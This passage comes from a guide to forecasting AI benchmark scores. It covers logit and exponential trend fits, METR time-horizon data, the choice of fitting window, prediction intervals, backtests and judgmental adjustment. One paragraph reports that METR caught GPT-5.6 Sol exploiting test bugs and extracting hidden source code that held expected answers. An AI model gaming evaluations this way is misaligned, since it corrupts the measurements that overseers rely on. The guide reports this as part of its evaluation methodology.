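The data are the record-setting scores, each dated by the release of the system that achieved it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted their trend this way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using only systems that were the best available at release. Forecasters should also note the version of the test and the software around the model, because both can change a score. Scores can be published well after a system's release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it typically needs at least one or two weeks to test a model and sometimes publishes much later. A forecast of the scores that will be public on 31 December therefore mostly concerns systems released some weeks earlier.

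The best published score stays flat between records, so it falls below a trend line fitted to the records until the next one is set. If records come every 70 days and the quantity doubles every 131 days, the average shortfall is 35 days of growth, or about 17%. Fitting to the best score on the first of each month avoids this, but it counts the same record several times and makes the data look more plentiful than they are.

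A percentage score can't pass 100%, so a straight line through percentages eventually gives impossible forecasts. The usual remedy is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. For a score p, written as a fraction,

z = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. The forecaster fits a straight line, z = a + b × t, where t is time, and converts the result back into a score:

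p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × t)).

Under this rule, the odds p / (1 − p) grow by the same factor every year. Suppose the best score rose from 40% to 60% last year. The odds went from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25. The forecast is therefore 77% for next year (odds of 3.4) and 88% for the year after. A straight line in percentages would give 80% and then 100%.

The logit also follows from a plausible model of what benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues assume that each system m has a single capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

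score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a logit back into a fraction. If the capability of the best systems rises by r units a year, the logit of the best score rises by α × r a year, which is a straight line. Benchmarks whose questions are all about equally hard have a large α, so systems pass from failing most of the questions to answering nearly all of them in a short time. Ho and colleagues fitted the model to 1,324 scores of 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average.

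Some measures have no upper limit, and for these it is common to assume exponential growth. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a system completes with a stated success rate. If the horizon is H₀ on date t₀ and doubles every d days, then

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀) / d).

To estimate the doubling time d, the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. If the slope is b per day, d = ln 2 / b. METR compared the exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejected the S-shaped logistic curve because the data showed no sign of slowing, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

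The fit itself is ordinary least squares. With t̄ and z̄ as the averages of the dates and the transformed scores,

b = Σ(t − t̄)(z − z̄) / Σ(t − t̄)² and a = z̄ − b × t̄.

To extend the trend, the forecaster can read off the fitted line or start from the latest record and apply the fitted slope. The fitted line may give a forecast below the current record, which is impossible because a record cannot fall. Starting from the latest record avoids this but carries any luck or measurement error in that record into the forecast. Economists face the same trade-off when they correct a model's forecast by its latest error.

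### The choice of window

The fitting window is the span of past data used in the fit, and changing it can alter the forecast more than any other choice. METR (2026) published version 1.1 of its time-horizon measurements in January 2026. It included three doubling times for the 50% horizon, which differ only in where the data begin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the table, at 320 minutes. It was released on 24 November 2025, 402 days before 31 December 2026.

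| Data used in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in 402 days | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 4.1 times | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 8.4 times | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 23.2 times | 124 hours |

For the middle row, 402 / 130.8 is 3.07 doublings. This multiplies the starting value of 320 minutes by 2^3.07, or 8.4, which gives about 2,690 minutes, or 45 hours. The forecasts differ by a factor of 5.6 even though they use the same data, curve and starting point.

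Long windows even out temporary bursts and slumps. But METR did not re-test its oldest models on the new tasks, so the window from 2019 combines old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new measurements of later systems. Short windows reflect whatever is driving progress now. Ho and colleagues found a break in their own capability series in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They link faster progress since late 2024 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

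Short windows also contain few records. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the January update, notes that METR based its first estimate of a faster trend since 2024 on six data points. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

A forecaster with no strong reason to prefer one window can average the three forecasts on the logarithmic scale, which gives about 50 hours. This average is a compromise between different accounts of the past, and it is close to the middle window's forecast. If the series has one clear and well-understood break, it is better to start the window there.

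Finding such a break in recent data is hard. Ho and colleagues simulated series in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and with moderate noise their method detected the change within two or three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. A forecaster who restarts the window whenever a test like this is positive will often fit noise.

Two developers' internal figures from late 2026 show how hard it is to decide how much past data to use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed unpublished data at Anthropic and reported in November that the company's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. OpenAI uses an internal version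 of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks by the method of Ho and colleagues. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version has grown by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Neither figure justifies discarding all data from before autumn 2025 when forecasting a public benchmark.

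### What an interval covers

Textbook formulas give an interval around an extended line. With n data points, a typical scatter s around the line and a multiplier k for the desired coverage, the interval for date t is

a + b × t ± k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²).

The last term under the root grows as the forecast moves away from the data. Suppose there are six records, two months apart, with a scatter of 0.3 logits, and the line reaches 73% a year after the last record. The square root is then 2.3, k is 1.53 for 80% coverage, and the interval extends 1.06 logits on either side of the line. Converted back into scores, it runs from 49% to 89%. The upper side is shorter because the conversion compresses differences near the top of the scale.

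That interval assumes that the line will stay straight and that the window was right. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, implies a time horizon of 30 to 72 hours at the end of 2026. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5's own horizon, 170 to 729 minutes, implies 24 to 102 hours if the doubling time is held at 130.8 days. Neither range includes the 22 hours or the 124 hours that the other two windows give. Forecasters should therefore fit the trend over several reasonable windows and make the final interval wide enough to include the results.

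Forecasts of record scores are also uncertain because the next improvement may be tiny or very large. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) modeled how much each new record on machine-learning benchmarks improved on the last in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. The top of the 95% range for the next improvement, measured in logits, was about 54 times the bottom. Roughly 2% of actual improvements differed from the prediction by a factor of more than seven.

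### Scores near zero and near the ceiling

A trend needs scores that move for reasons other than luck, and scores close to zero often don't. On a test with n independent questions, the standard error of the logit is about

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

With 100 questions, the standard error of a score's logit is 0.2 at a score of 50% and 0.6 at 3%. Suppose the best score was 1% six months ago and is 3% now. Extending a straight line through the logits of these two scores by nine months gives a forecast of 14%. If the earlier system had answered one more question correctly and scored 2%, the forecast would be 5.5%. If it had answered none correctly, its logit would be undefined.

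ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how badly extrapolation from scores near zero can fail. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, a 178-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer, or 5.2 logits. A no-change forecast made in May would have missed by 82 points. A line fitted to the first few scores would have needed an extremely steep slope to come close, and a handful of solved puzzles could not have justified that slope.

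Ho and colleagues describe a related problem with new benchmarks. Few systems do well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and the model probably overestimates how hard the benchmarks are. A forecaster can instead borrow a slope from similar older benchmarks or use a general capability trend. Ho and colleagues suggest the second option for benchmarks with few results, provided the forecaster checks that the new test depends on the same general capability. Their model predicted scores that were too low for some Claude systems on a coding benchmark and too high for several on an image-understanding benchmark. When the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3%, the most defensible baseline would have been a very wide interval.

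Near the top, the trouble comes from faulty questions. If some questions have wrong reference answers, even a perfect system can't be sure of reaching 100%. At the bottom, multiple-choice tests have a floor, 25% for four options, that guessing alone reaches. The forecaster can replace the logit with

z = ln((p − g) / (c − p)),

where g is the floor and c the ceiling. Suppose the best score on a test without a guessing floor rose from 80% to 90% last year. With a ceiling of 100%, the forecast for next year is 95.3%. With a ceiling of 95%, it is 93.5%, although the corrected logit has been rising faster. A difference of under two points may matter little for a general forecast, but it decides a question such as whether any system will exceed 95%.

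A benchmark's true ceiling is seldom known in advance. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, had been in use for over a year when Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some problems with errors can still be scored correctly, so the old ceiling may have been well above 58%, but forecasters had no sound basis for assuming it was 100%.

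### When the test changes

Corrections also mean that old and new scores on a benchmark are not directly comparable. The hardest part of FrontierMath, for example, went from 50 problems to 43. It is safest to fit the trend only to scores from one version, including those of older systems re-tested on it. If there are too few, the forecaster can use systems scored on both versions to estimate how to convert scores from one to the other.

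Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried converting scores from an older test to a newer one for two pairs of tests. The first pair was MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For six systems scored on both, the difference was close to constant in logits but not in percentage points, so a forecaster could convert by adding a fixed number of logits. Adding a constant was not enough for the second pair, METR's two task sets. For seven systems, a rise of 1 in the logarithm of the old time horizon corresponded to a rise of 1.21 in the logarithm of the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). This means that when the old horizon doubled, the new one grew by a factor of about 2.3.

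METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it revised its task set, although no AI system had changed. Version 1.1 of the set increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

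Less than two months later, on 3 March, the estimates changed again because METR removed a penalty from its software. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the penalty had made these curves too shallow. METR (2026) reported that removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time since 2023 after the correction as about 129 days. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the middle forecast for the end of 2026 falls from 45 hours to 37.

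Other defensible choices matter as much or more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. On private tasks alone it was 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not used in training. The horizon would fall to 9 hours if METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, because the fitted curve could then drop more steeply. Adjusting for errors in the estimated task lengths might cut the horizon by 25% to 40%. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had times from humans who had completed them.

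Evaluators must also decide how to score cheating. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to exploit bugs in the tests or break a task's rules. METR detected more of these attempts than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

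The end-of-2026 forecasts can't be reliably checked with the task set they are based on. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1, in which no task takes a human more than 30 hours, and all three forecasts are above 16 hours. In November METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the assessment adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. These extend the range of measurement but may also change the trend, as the previous update did. A forecaster should therefore name the version of the test and state what happens to the forecast if METR replaces it.

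### How accurate extrapolation has been

Before trusting a baseline, the forecaster should apply the same rule using only the data published by an earlier date, then compare the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for several dates gives a set of errors at the horizon of interest, which are a better guide to the width of the prediction interval than the scatter around the fitted line. The test should also include a no-change forecast as the minimum standard for the baseline to beat. Most AI benchmarks have only one or two separate one-year periods to test on, and few published studies test forecasts a year ahead.

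METR's series allows a simple test of these rules. In March 2025 METR published a doubling time of about seven months, based on data since 2019, and noted that the trend since 2024 might be faster, with a doubling every three to five months. The best model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. The table shows what each rule gives when extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the release of Claude Opus 4.6.

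| Rule available in March 2025 | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Measured horizon divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.0 hour | 12.0 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.1 hours | 3.9 |
| Doubling every 5 months | 4.8 hours | 2.5 |
| Doubling every 3 months | 13.8 hours | 0.9 |

The long-window baseline was far more accurate than a forecast of no change, but it was too low by a factor of almost four. The change of task set explains a little of the gap, since the seven-month trend gives 3.9 hours with Costa's conversion, still only a third of the measured value. The outcome fell within the range of the faster trend, which was estimated from six points. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) had already estimated about sixfold growth in the nine months after its paper, compared with the 2.4-fold growth that a seven-month doubling time implies.

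One success in one series doesn't show that the short window is the better rule in general, and it would have failed if the burst of 2024 had ended. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, identifies this as the basic limitation of extrapolation, which assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

Trends in an index of many benchmarks have held up better. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the capability of the best systems up to September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line slightly underestimated progress. They chose the cutoff to be as unfavorable as possible, just before the first reasoning models, and every system that later set a record was a reasoning model. An index is steadier partly because an unusual jump on one test affects it less, and partly because new tests replace those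 on which systems have reached the ceiling.

David Owen measured the same difference in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), but he extrapolated by training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) instead of by date. Across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the compute used for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes roughly 15 to 20 months. Owen's errors are not directly comparable to those of a forecast by date, because he knew how much compute each model had used, and a forecaster would also have to predict that.

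In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Govind Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on past results for 38 language models and then applied one to agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. The method predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, and then its benchmark score from the rating. They forecast that the best agents at the beginning of 2026 would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best published score at that time was about 81%. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because the forecasts left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer on each answer.

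Erdil and Sevilla studied far more benchmarks but asked a narrower question. They collected 1,552 records on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021, hid the last record on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted its size. They assumed that improvements, measured in logits, shrink as records accumulate, and they pooled data across benchmarks so that they could forecast even a series with only three improvements. The mean absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no change. On a measure that gives more weight to large misses, the errors were 16.9% and 24.0%.

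The no-change forecast was easy to beat in this test, which included only occasions on which a record fell. Forecasting the record on a given date also requires predicting whether and when it will be broken. Erdil and Sevilla did this only for speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Their method had an error of 3.2% eight weeks ahead, compared with 4.0% for the no-change forecast.

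*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared the no-change forecast, which uses only the latest result, with the common practice of averaging all past results regardless of date. The no-change forecast's mean absolute error was lower by about a third for forecasts of the next year and a fifth for forecasts of the next month. When scores are improving, old results help estimate the rate of improvement but are misleading as estimates of the current level.

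## Deciding whether there is a reason to depart from the baseline

After fitting a trend to a benchmark's past scores, a forecaster will often feel that the resulting forecast is too high or too low. This feeling justifies a judgmental adjustment only if it comes from extra information, meaning a relevant fact that the data behind the trend do not reflect. The forecaster should be able to name the fact, show that its effect is missing from the data, say whether it raises or lowers the expected score, and say how often similar facts have mattered before.

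A demand planner who knows that a supermarket chain will promote a brand of coffee in March can do all four. The contract gives the dates, the software fitted its baseline to months without promotions, promotions raise sales, and the company's records show how much sales rose during earlier promotions. Promotions are the most important reason for overriding demand forecasts. Fildes and colleagues ran an experiment in which forecasters received the average uplift from past promotions along with information of little or unknown value, because planning meetings commonly mix the two. A planner who raises the forecast because the coffee "has momentum" is only describing last quarter's sales again, and the baseline already includes those.

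Many reasons for adjusting a statistical forecast fail because the data already reflect them. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 studies and pointed out that past data largely reflect the changes that happened during the period they cover. Knowledge of the subject therefore helps mainly when it concerns recent or coming changes, such as a decision to stop marketing a product. It can also help when the forecaster knows that a past event, such as a strike, will not recur. They cite a survey of forecasters at 96 US corporations, in which the main reasons for changing a statistical forecast were knowledge of the environment (39%), knowledge of the product (30%) and past experience (26%). Past experience is the weakest of these reasons because the sales history already contains most of it.

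Forecasters also need to know what kind of change to expect. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes a scheme by Marmier and Cheikhrouhou that divides factors into transient factors, transferred impacts, quantum jumps and trend changes. For benchmark scores, a delay that moves a release from December to January transfers a gain from one year to the next. A new method that lifts all later scores is a quantum jump, and a slowdown in the growth of computing power changes the trend. Transient effects are rare because the best published score can't fall. De Baets and Harvey, in *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, classify an event's own properties separately from its impact. This is useful because a forecaster can be certain that a system will come out on 3 March and have almost no idea what it will score.

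### Meehl's broken leg

The standard example of a good override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night. Someone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Anyone can verify the injury, and people know from other broken legs that he will stay home. His past Fridays probably include no broken legs, so the formula could not have taken them into account.

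Meehl meant this as an exception. Armstrong and Collopy cite Grove and Meehl's later count of 136 studies that compared experts with statistical models. The models were more accurate in 64, the experts in eight, and the other 64 were ties. These studies mostly concern predictions about individual cases, such as patients. Armstrong and Collopy knew of no similar count for forecasts over time, where they thought judgment could do better in the short term.

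The main objection to Meehl's broken-leg exception is that people apply it too often. Suppose the formula predicts on 100 Fridays that the professor will go, and he goes on 90 of them. A broken leg explains two of the ten absences, so an observer who overrides the formula only for the broken leg is right 92 times. A second observer also overrides it on ten other Fridays, because the professor looks tired or the film has had poor reviews, but these signs turn out to be irrelevant. The professor goes on about nine of those ten Fridays, so this observer is right only about 84 times, compared with 90 for the formula alone. Overriding the formula because of a sign improves accuracy only if the professor stays at home more than half the time when that sign is present. Meehl accepted the objection, and in a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust he argued that clinicians who are free to override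 a formula find too many exceptions.

Plausible explanations are easy to invent. Fildes and Goodwin retell the story of a Nobel laureate who published a hypothesis to explain an oddity in an economic series. The oddity later proved to be an arithmetic error. They also describe a day in December 2003 when US Treasury prices rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture of Saddam Hussein. Even when a special event is real, forecasters tend to give it too much weight, according to work by Bolger and Harvey that *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) cites.

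The forecaster should move the central forecast away from the trend only if there is a reason to think the trend is wrong in a particular direction. This holds even when the trend rests on little data. A benchmark trend may rest on a dozen records, whereas Meehl's formula had plenty of data behind it, so perhaps the forecaster should defer to the trend less. But a lack of data doesn't strengthen a weak reason for departing from it. If the data are so thin that the trend could be badly wrong in either direction, the forecaster should widen the interval.

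### Adjusting without extra information

Armstrong and Collopy summarize several experiments in which people adjusted forecasts with little information beyond the data. Carbone and colleagues (1983) gave people 25 real series with only their titles and dates, and the adjustments tended to reduce accuracy. Willemain found that adjustments improved forecasts of artificial series, but a later study of 24 real series found no advantage. Sanders (1992) found some gains on simulated series with little noise, especially when the level had suddenly stepped up or down. The participants had presumably noticed a break that the statistical method was slow to adjust to. Someone who notices such a break can refit the baseline, and Armstrong and Collopy prefer making a new forecast to revising the old one.

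People also find it hard to defer to a model that is better than they are. Lim and O'Connor (1995), in *Judgemental adjustment of initial forecasts*, ran three experiments in which people made a forecast, saw a statistical one and could then revise their own. They varied how reliable the statistical forecast was. Participants gave too much weight to their own forecasts, increasingly so as the experiments went on, and decision support did not help. According to Armstrong and Collopy, the tendency persisted even when participants saw how reliable the model was and how inaccurate their own first forecasts had been.

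Simple arithmetic shows how much this can cost. Suppose a person's forecasts and a model's are both unbiased, with independent errors of typical size σ_p and σ_m. The best weight on the model is

w = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²).

If the person's typical error is twice the model's, the model should get 80% of the weight, which makes the combined forecast's typical error 11% smaller than the model's. Equal weights make it 12% larger than the model's, and giving the model only a third of the weight makes it 37% larger. Armstrong and Collopy recommend equal weights when nobody knows which forecast is better. Under these assumptions, equal weights beat the model alone as long as the person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's.

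In these experiments there was often no good reason to override the statistical forecast. *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events* (Goodwin and Fildes, 1999) tested series where there sometimes was, because occasional events such as sales promotions disturbed their regular patterns. The experiment varied the complexity of the pattern, the noise, how noticeable and how informative the cue about the event was, and whether and how participants saw a statistical forecast. Seeing one helped under some conditions, but participants used it badly, changing it when it was highly reliable and ignoring it when it would have been an ideal base for an adjustment. For a promotion month, the sensible method is to take the forecast for a normal month and add the promotion's effect, but many participants apparently made up a new number instead. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the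 field's theory and practice, adds that explaining how the statistical forecast worked improved adjustments in this experiment when the series had a simple pattern.

Goodwin (2000) tested three simple remedies for these habits. One kept the statistical forecast unless the forecaster explicitly asked to change it, and another required the forecaster to record a reason for any change. Both led people to make better use of the statistical forecast and improved accuracy. The third, which asked for the size of the adjustment instead of a revised forecast, was less successful. The experiment doesn't show why recording a reason helped. It may have exposed bad reasons or just made changes more trouble.

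Companies rarely follow this advice. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but the four companies they observed kept patchy notes at best. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system with a similar requirement, in which a language model can revise a statistical forecast only through a limited set of actions that must be supported by evidence.

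Armstrong and Collopy suggest having experts choose their adjustments before they see the model's forecast, so that they can't react to the number. They knew of no test of this idea. A forecaster can easily try it on an AI benchmark by listing the relevant facts before fitting the trend.

### Steep lines and distrusted formulas

A forecaster may also reject a trend because it looks too steep. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, list damping, the tendency to predict less growth than a long-term trend implies, among the known habits of human forecasters. The way a series is presented also matters. *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* reports a laboratory experiment with 350 MBA students and 18 series, in which the students' forecasts responded to both trend and presentation differently from those of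 a simple regression. Armstrong and Collopy describe work by Harvey and Bolger, who found that people underestimated the steepness of trends more when they read the data from tables than when they saw graphs.

People make much larger errors when forecasting exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend rapidly growing series by intuition. Typically, two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them did not help. Engler, Hutzler and Hawelka (2024), in the special issue, found that plotting such series on a logarithmic scale improved forecasts but did not remove the difficulty.

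METR's time horizon is this kind of series. Suppose it has gone from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours at four-month intervals. If it keeps doubling at that rate, it will reach 64 hours in another year. Someone who expects the last gain of 4 hours to repeat every four months will predict 20 hours, and may believe this is the cautious reading of the data.

Damping isn't always a mistake, however. Harvey and Reimers (2013) considered whether people damp trends because they have adapted to a world in which trends tend to flatten. If AI benchmark trends also tend to flatten, their histories should show it, and the forecaster can build damping into the baseline and test it on earlier dates. Any further adjustment would still need a reason specific to the benchmark being forecast.

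Forecasters may also depart from a baseline because they distrust formulas. In five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's predictions or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm perform and make errors were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The same researchers found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. They also performed better as a result, because they would otherwise have relied on their own judgment.

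Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in six experiments. Ordinary people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The people who turned away from the algorithm in Dietvorst's studies had seen it make mistakes, and the preference for the algorithm in Logg's experiments weakened when people compared its estimate with their own instead of another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result. In the special issue, Harvey and De Baets (2024) also reconcile earlier conflicting results, by comparing forecasts from cues with forecasts from past data.

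Benchmark forecasters are usually in a position that leads people to rely too little on a formula, because they have seen trends fail and are weighing the formula against their own opinion. METR's seven-month doubling time from March 2025 turned out to be too long. Forecasters can easily remember that as a failure of extrapolation and forget that a forecast of no change was three times further off.

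Overconfidence makes people less willing to consult a formula. Sieck and Arkes asked participants to judge from five cues whether a prospective juror favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did and performed worse than the equation. Telling them which answers were right didn't reduce their overconfidence, and neither did ordinary feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Only an enhanced version of that feedback, tested in the third experiment, made participants rely on the equation more.

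### Facts about AI that may pass

Suppose a forecaster fitted the trend to record scores up to June, when the best was 60%, and a developer announces a score of 70% in September. If the trend already predicted 68% for September, only two of the ten points are new information. A forecaster who adds all ten to the baseline counts the other eight twice. It is better to add the new score to the data and refit the trend.

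An audit that finds faulty questions, and so a practical ceiling below 100%, also provides information that the fitted scores may lack. The lower ceiling hardly matters when scores are far below it, but matters much more when they are close to it. For example, if the best score rose from 40% to 50% last year, the forecast for next year is 60% with a ceiling of 100% and 59.5% with a ceiling of 90%. The direction of the adjustment also depends on whether the questions are corrected, because correcting them removes the low ceiling.

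Scheduled releases are harder to classify because the trend already reflects the effects of past releases. How much a scheduled release should change a forecast depends on the forecast's horizon. If records on a benchmark are broken at random, once every 70 days on average, the chance of no new record in the next 30 days is e^(−30/70), or 65%. Suppose a developer then announces a major system for next week. If four out of five of its major systems have set a record on this benchmark, and all other developers together set one every 140 days on average, the chance of no record falls to 0.2 × e^(−30/140), or 16%. For a forecast a year ahead, the trend already assumes about five new records, and the announced system is only the likely source of one of them.

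New training methods call for the same kind of count. Suppose the best score has been rising by 1.2 logits a year, thanks to about four new methods a year that each add 0.3. Researchers then publish another method with a measured gain of 0.3 logits. The trend for next year already includes four of these, so the new one justifies no adjustment. If its measured gain is 0.9 logits and it takes the place of an ordinary method, the extra information is worth 0.6. Starting from a best score of 60%, the three possible forecasts for next year are:

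| Treatment of the 0.9-logit method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 83% |
| Add only the excess over an ordinary method | 90% |
| Add the whole gain | 92% |

In practice, nobody has such a tidy list of methods and gains, but the forecaster can still ask whether the new method's gain is larger than those that drove the trend, and whether anyone has measured it on leading systems and on a similar test. A gain measured on a small model may overlap with improvements that leading developers have already made. An advance of typical size is not a reason to raise the forecast, even if it is exciting.

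### Reasons that fail as stated

Some common reasons do not identify anything the trend lacks, although a more specific claim behind them might.

| Reason as stated | Why it fails | A claim that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is hard | Low past scores already reflect its difficulty | All the unsolved questions belong to a tier on which no system has scored |
| Progress must slow | It gives no date or cause, and a logit trend already slows near the ceiling | Leading developers will increase computing power half as fast next year as last year |
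| AI has improved enormously | The trend measures that improvement | Systems released since the last data point are well above trend on similar tests |

The claim about unsolved questions can justify departing from the baseline because a combined score hides which questions remain unsolved. If 70% of the questions are easy and 30% are very hard, the best score can climb smoothly to 65% while no system solves any of the hard ones. A straight line fitted in logits continues past 70% regardless of how hard the remaining questions are.

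General arguments about long-run forces can also be right. In 1980 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon that the real prices of five metals would continue rising over the next ten years. Simon expected them to fall, because better exploration, cheaper extraction and substitutes had pushed prices down in the long run, and he was right about all five. Armstrong and Collopy use the case to argue against extending a recent trend that conflicts with known causes. But Simon could point to a long record of falling prices. A forecaster who argues that progress must slow would need similar evidence, such as a collection of older benchmarks on which the logit trend flattened well before the ceiling. A single decade of metal prices is also weak evidence for a general rule.

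*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends METR's time-horizon trend to predict when AI could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. It gives several reasons why simply extending the trend may fail. Growth in computing power, investment or staff may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling of the horizon may become easier than the last. The model includes these effects as explicit assumptions, in line with Armstrong and Collopy's conclusion that judgment works best as an input to a statistical method and worst as a revision of its output.

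Doing so makes the judgments visible, but they are still judgments. The creators say many of the model's values are intuitive guesses. Their median date for full automation of coding is three to five years later than in their April 2025 model, and changes to the model account for more of this shift than new data does.

Two of the forecasters also compare the model's output with their overall views. Eli Lifland moves his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown faults in the model and for shortages of training data. A data shortage is a specific reason to expect a later date, though he calls its effect a guess. The allowance for unknown faults isn't based on any specific fact about AI, but it has a small track record. He made the same kind of change to the earlier model, from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate. This is only one case,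 and he is judging his own change before the outcome is known.

Daniel Kokotajlo mostly follows the model when it conflicts with his intuition. He still gives some weight to his feeling that the milestone is less than five years away, citing AI's progress over the past five years and AI agents' improvement at coding over the past year. The time-horizon trend already measures much of that progress. His observation that deep learning has overcome one supposed limitation after another is more useful, because it is relevant to how often arguments for an imminent slowdown have been right. To turn it into evidence, someone would have to list those arguments with their dates and count how many were right.

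### Checklist before changing the number

- Write the fact in one sentence, with its date and source. If the sentence would have been equally true a year ago, the trend probably includes it.
- If the fact is a new score or a known ceiling, refit the trend with it instead of adjusting the result.
- If the fact is one of a regular flow, such as a release or a new method, count how many the fitting window contains and consider only the difference from the usual rate or size.
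- State the direction, and check whether the fact could just as easily push the score the other way.
- Look for earlier cases, including those in which a similar fact changed nothing. If there are none, or if it usually changed nothing, keep the baseline.
- Record the reason before entering the new forecast.

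## Choosing the size and spread of an adjustment

A forecaster who has information the trend does not reflect must decide how far to move the forecast. They can average their own figure with the baseline, keep whatever share of their adjustment past cases suggest, or multiply the probability of an event by its effect. If the information affects only the forecast's uncertainty, they should change the interval instead.

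### Averaging the model and the forecaster

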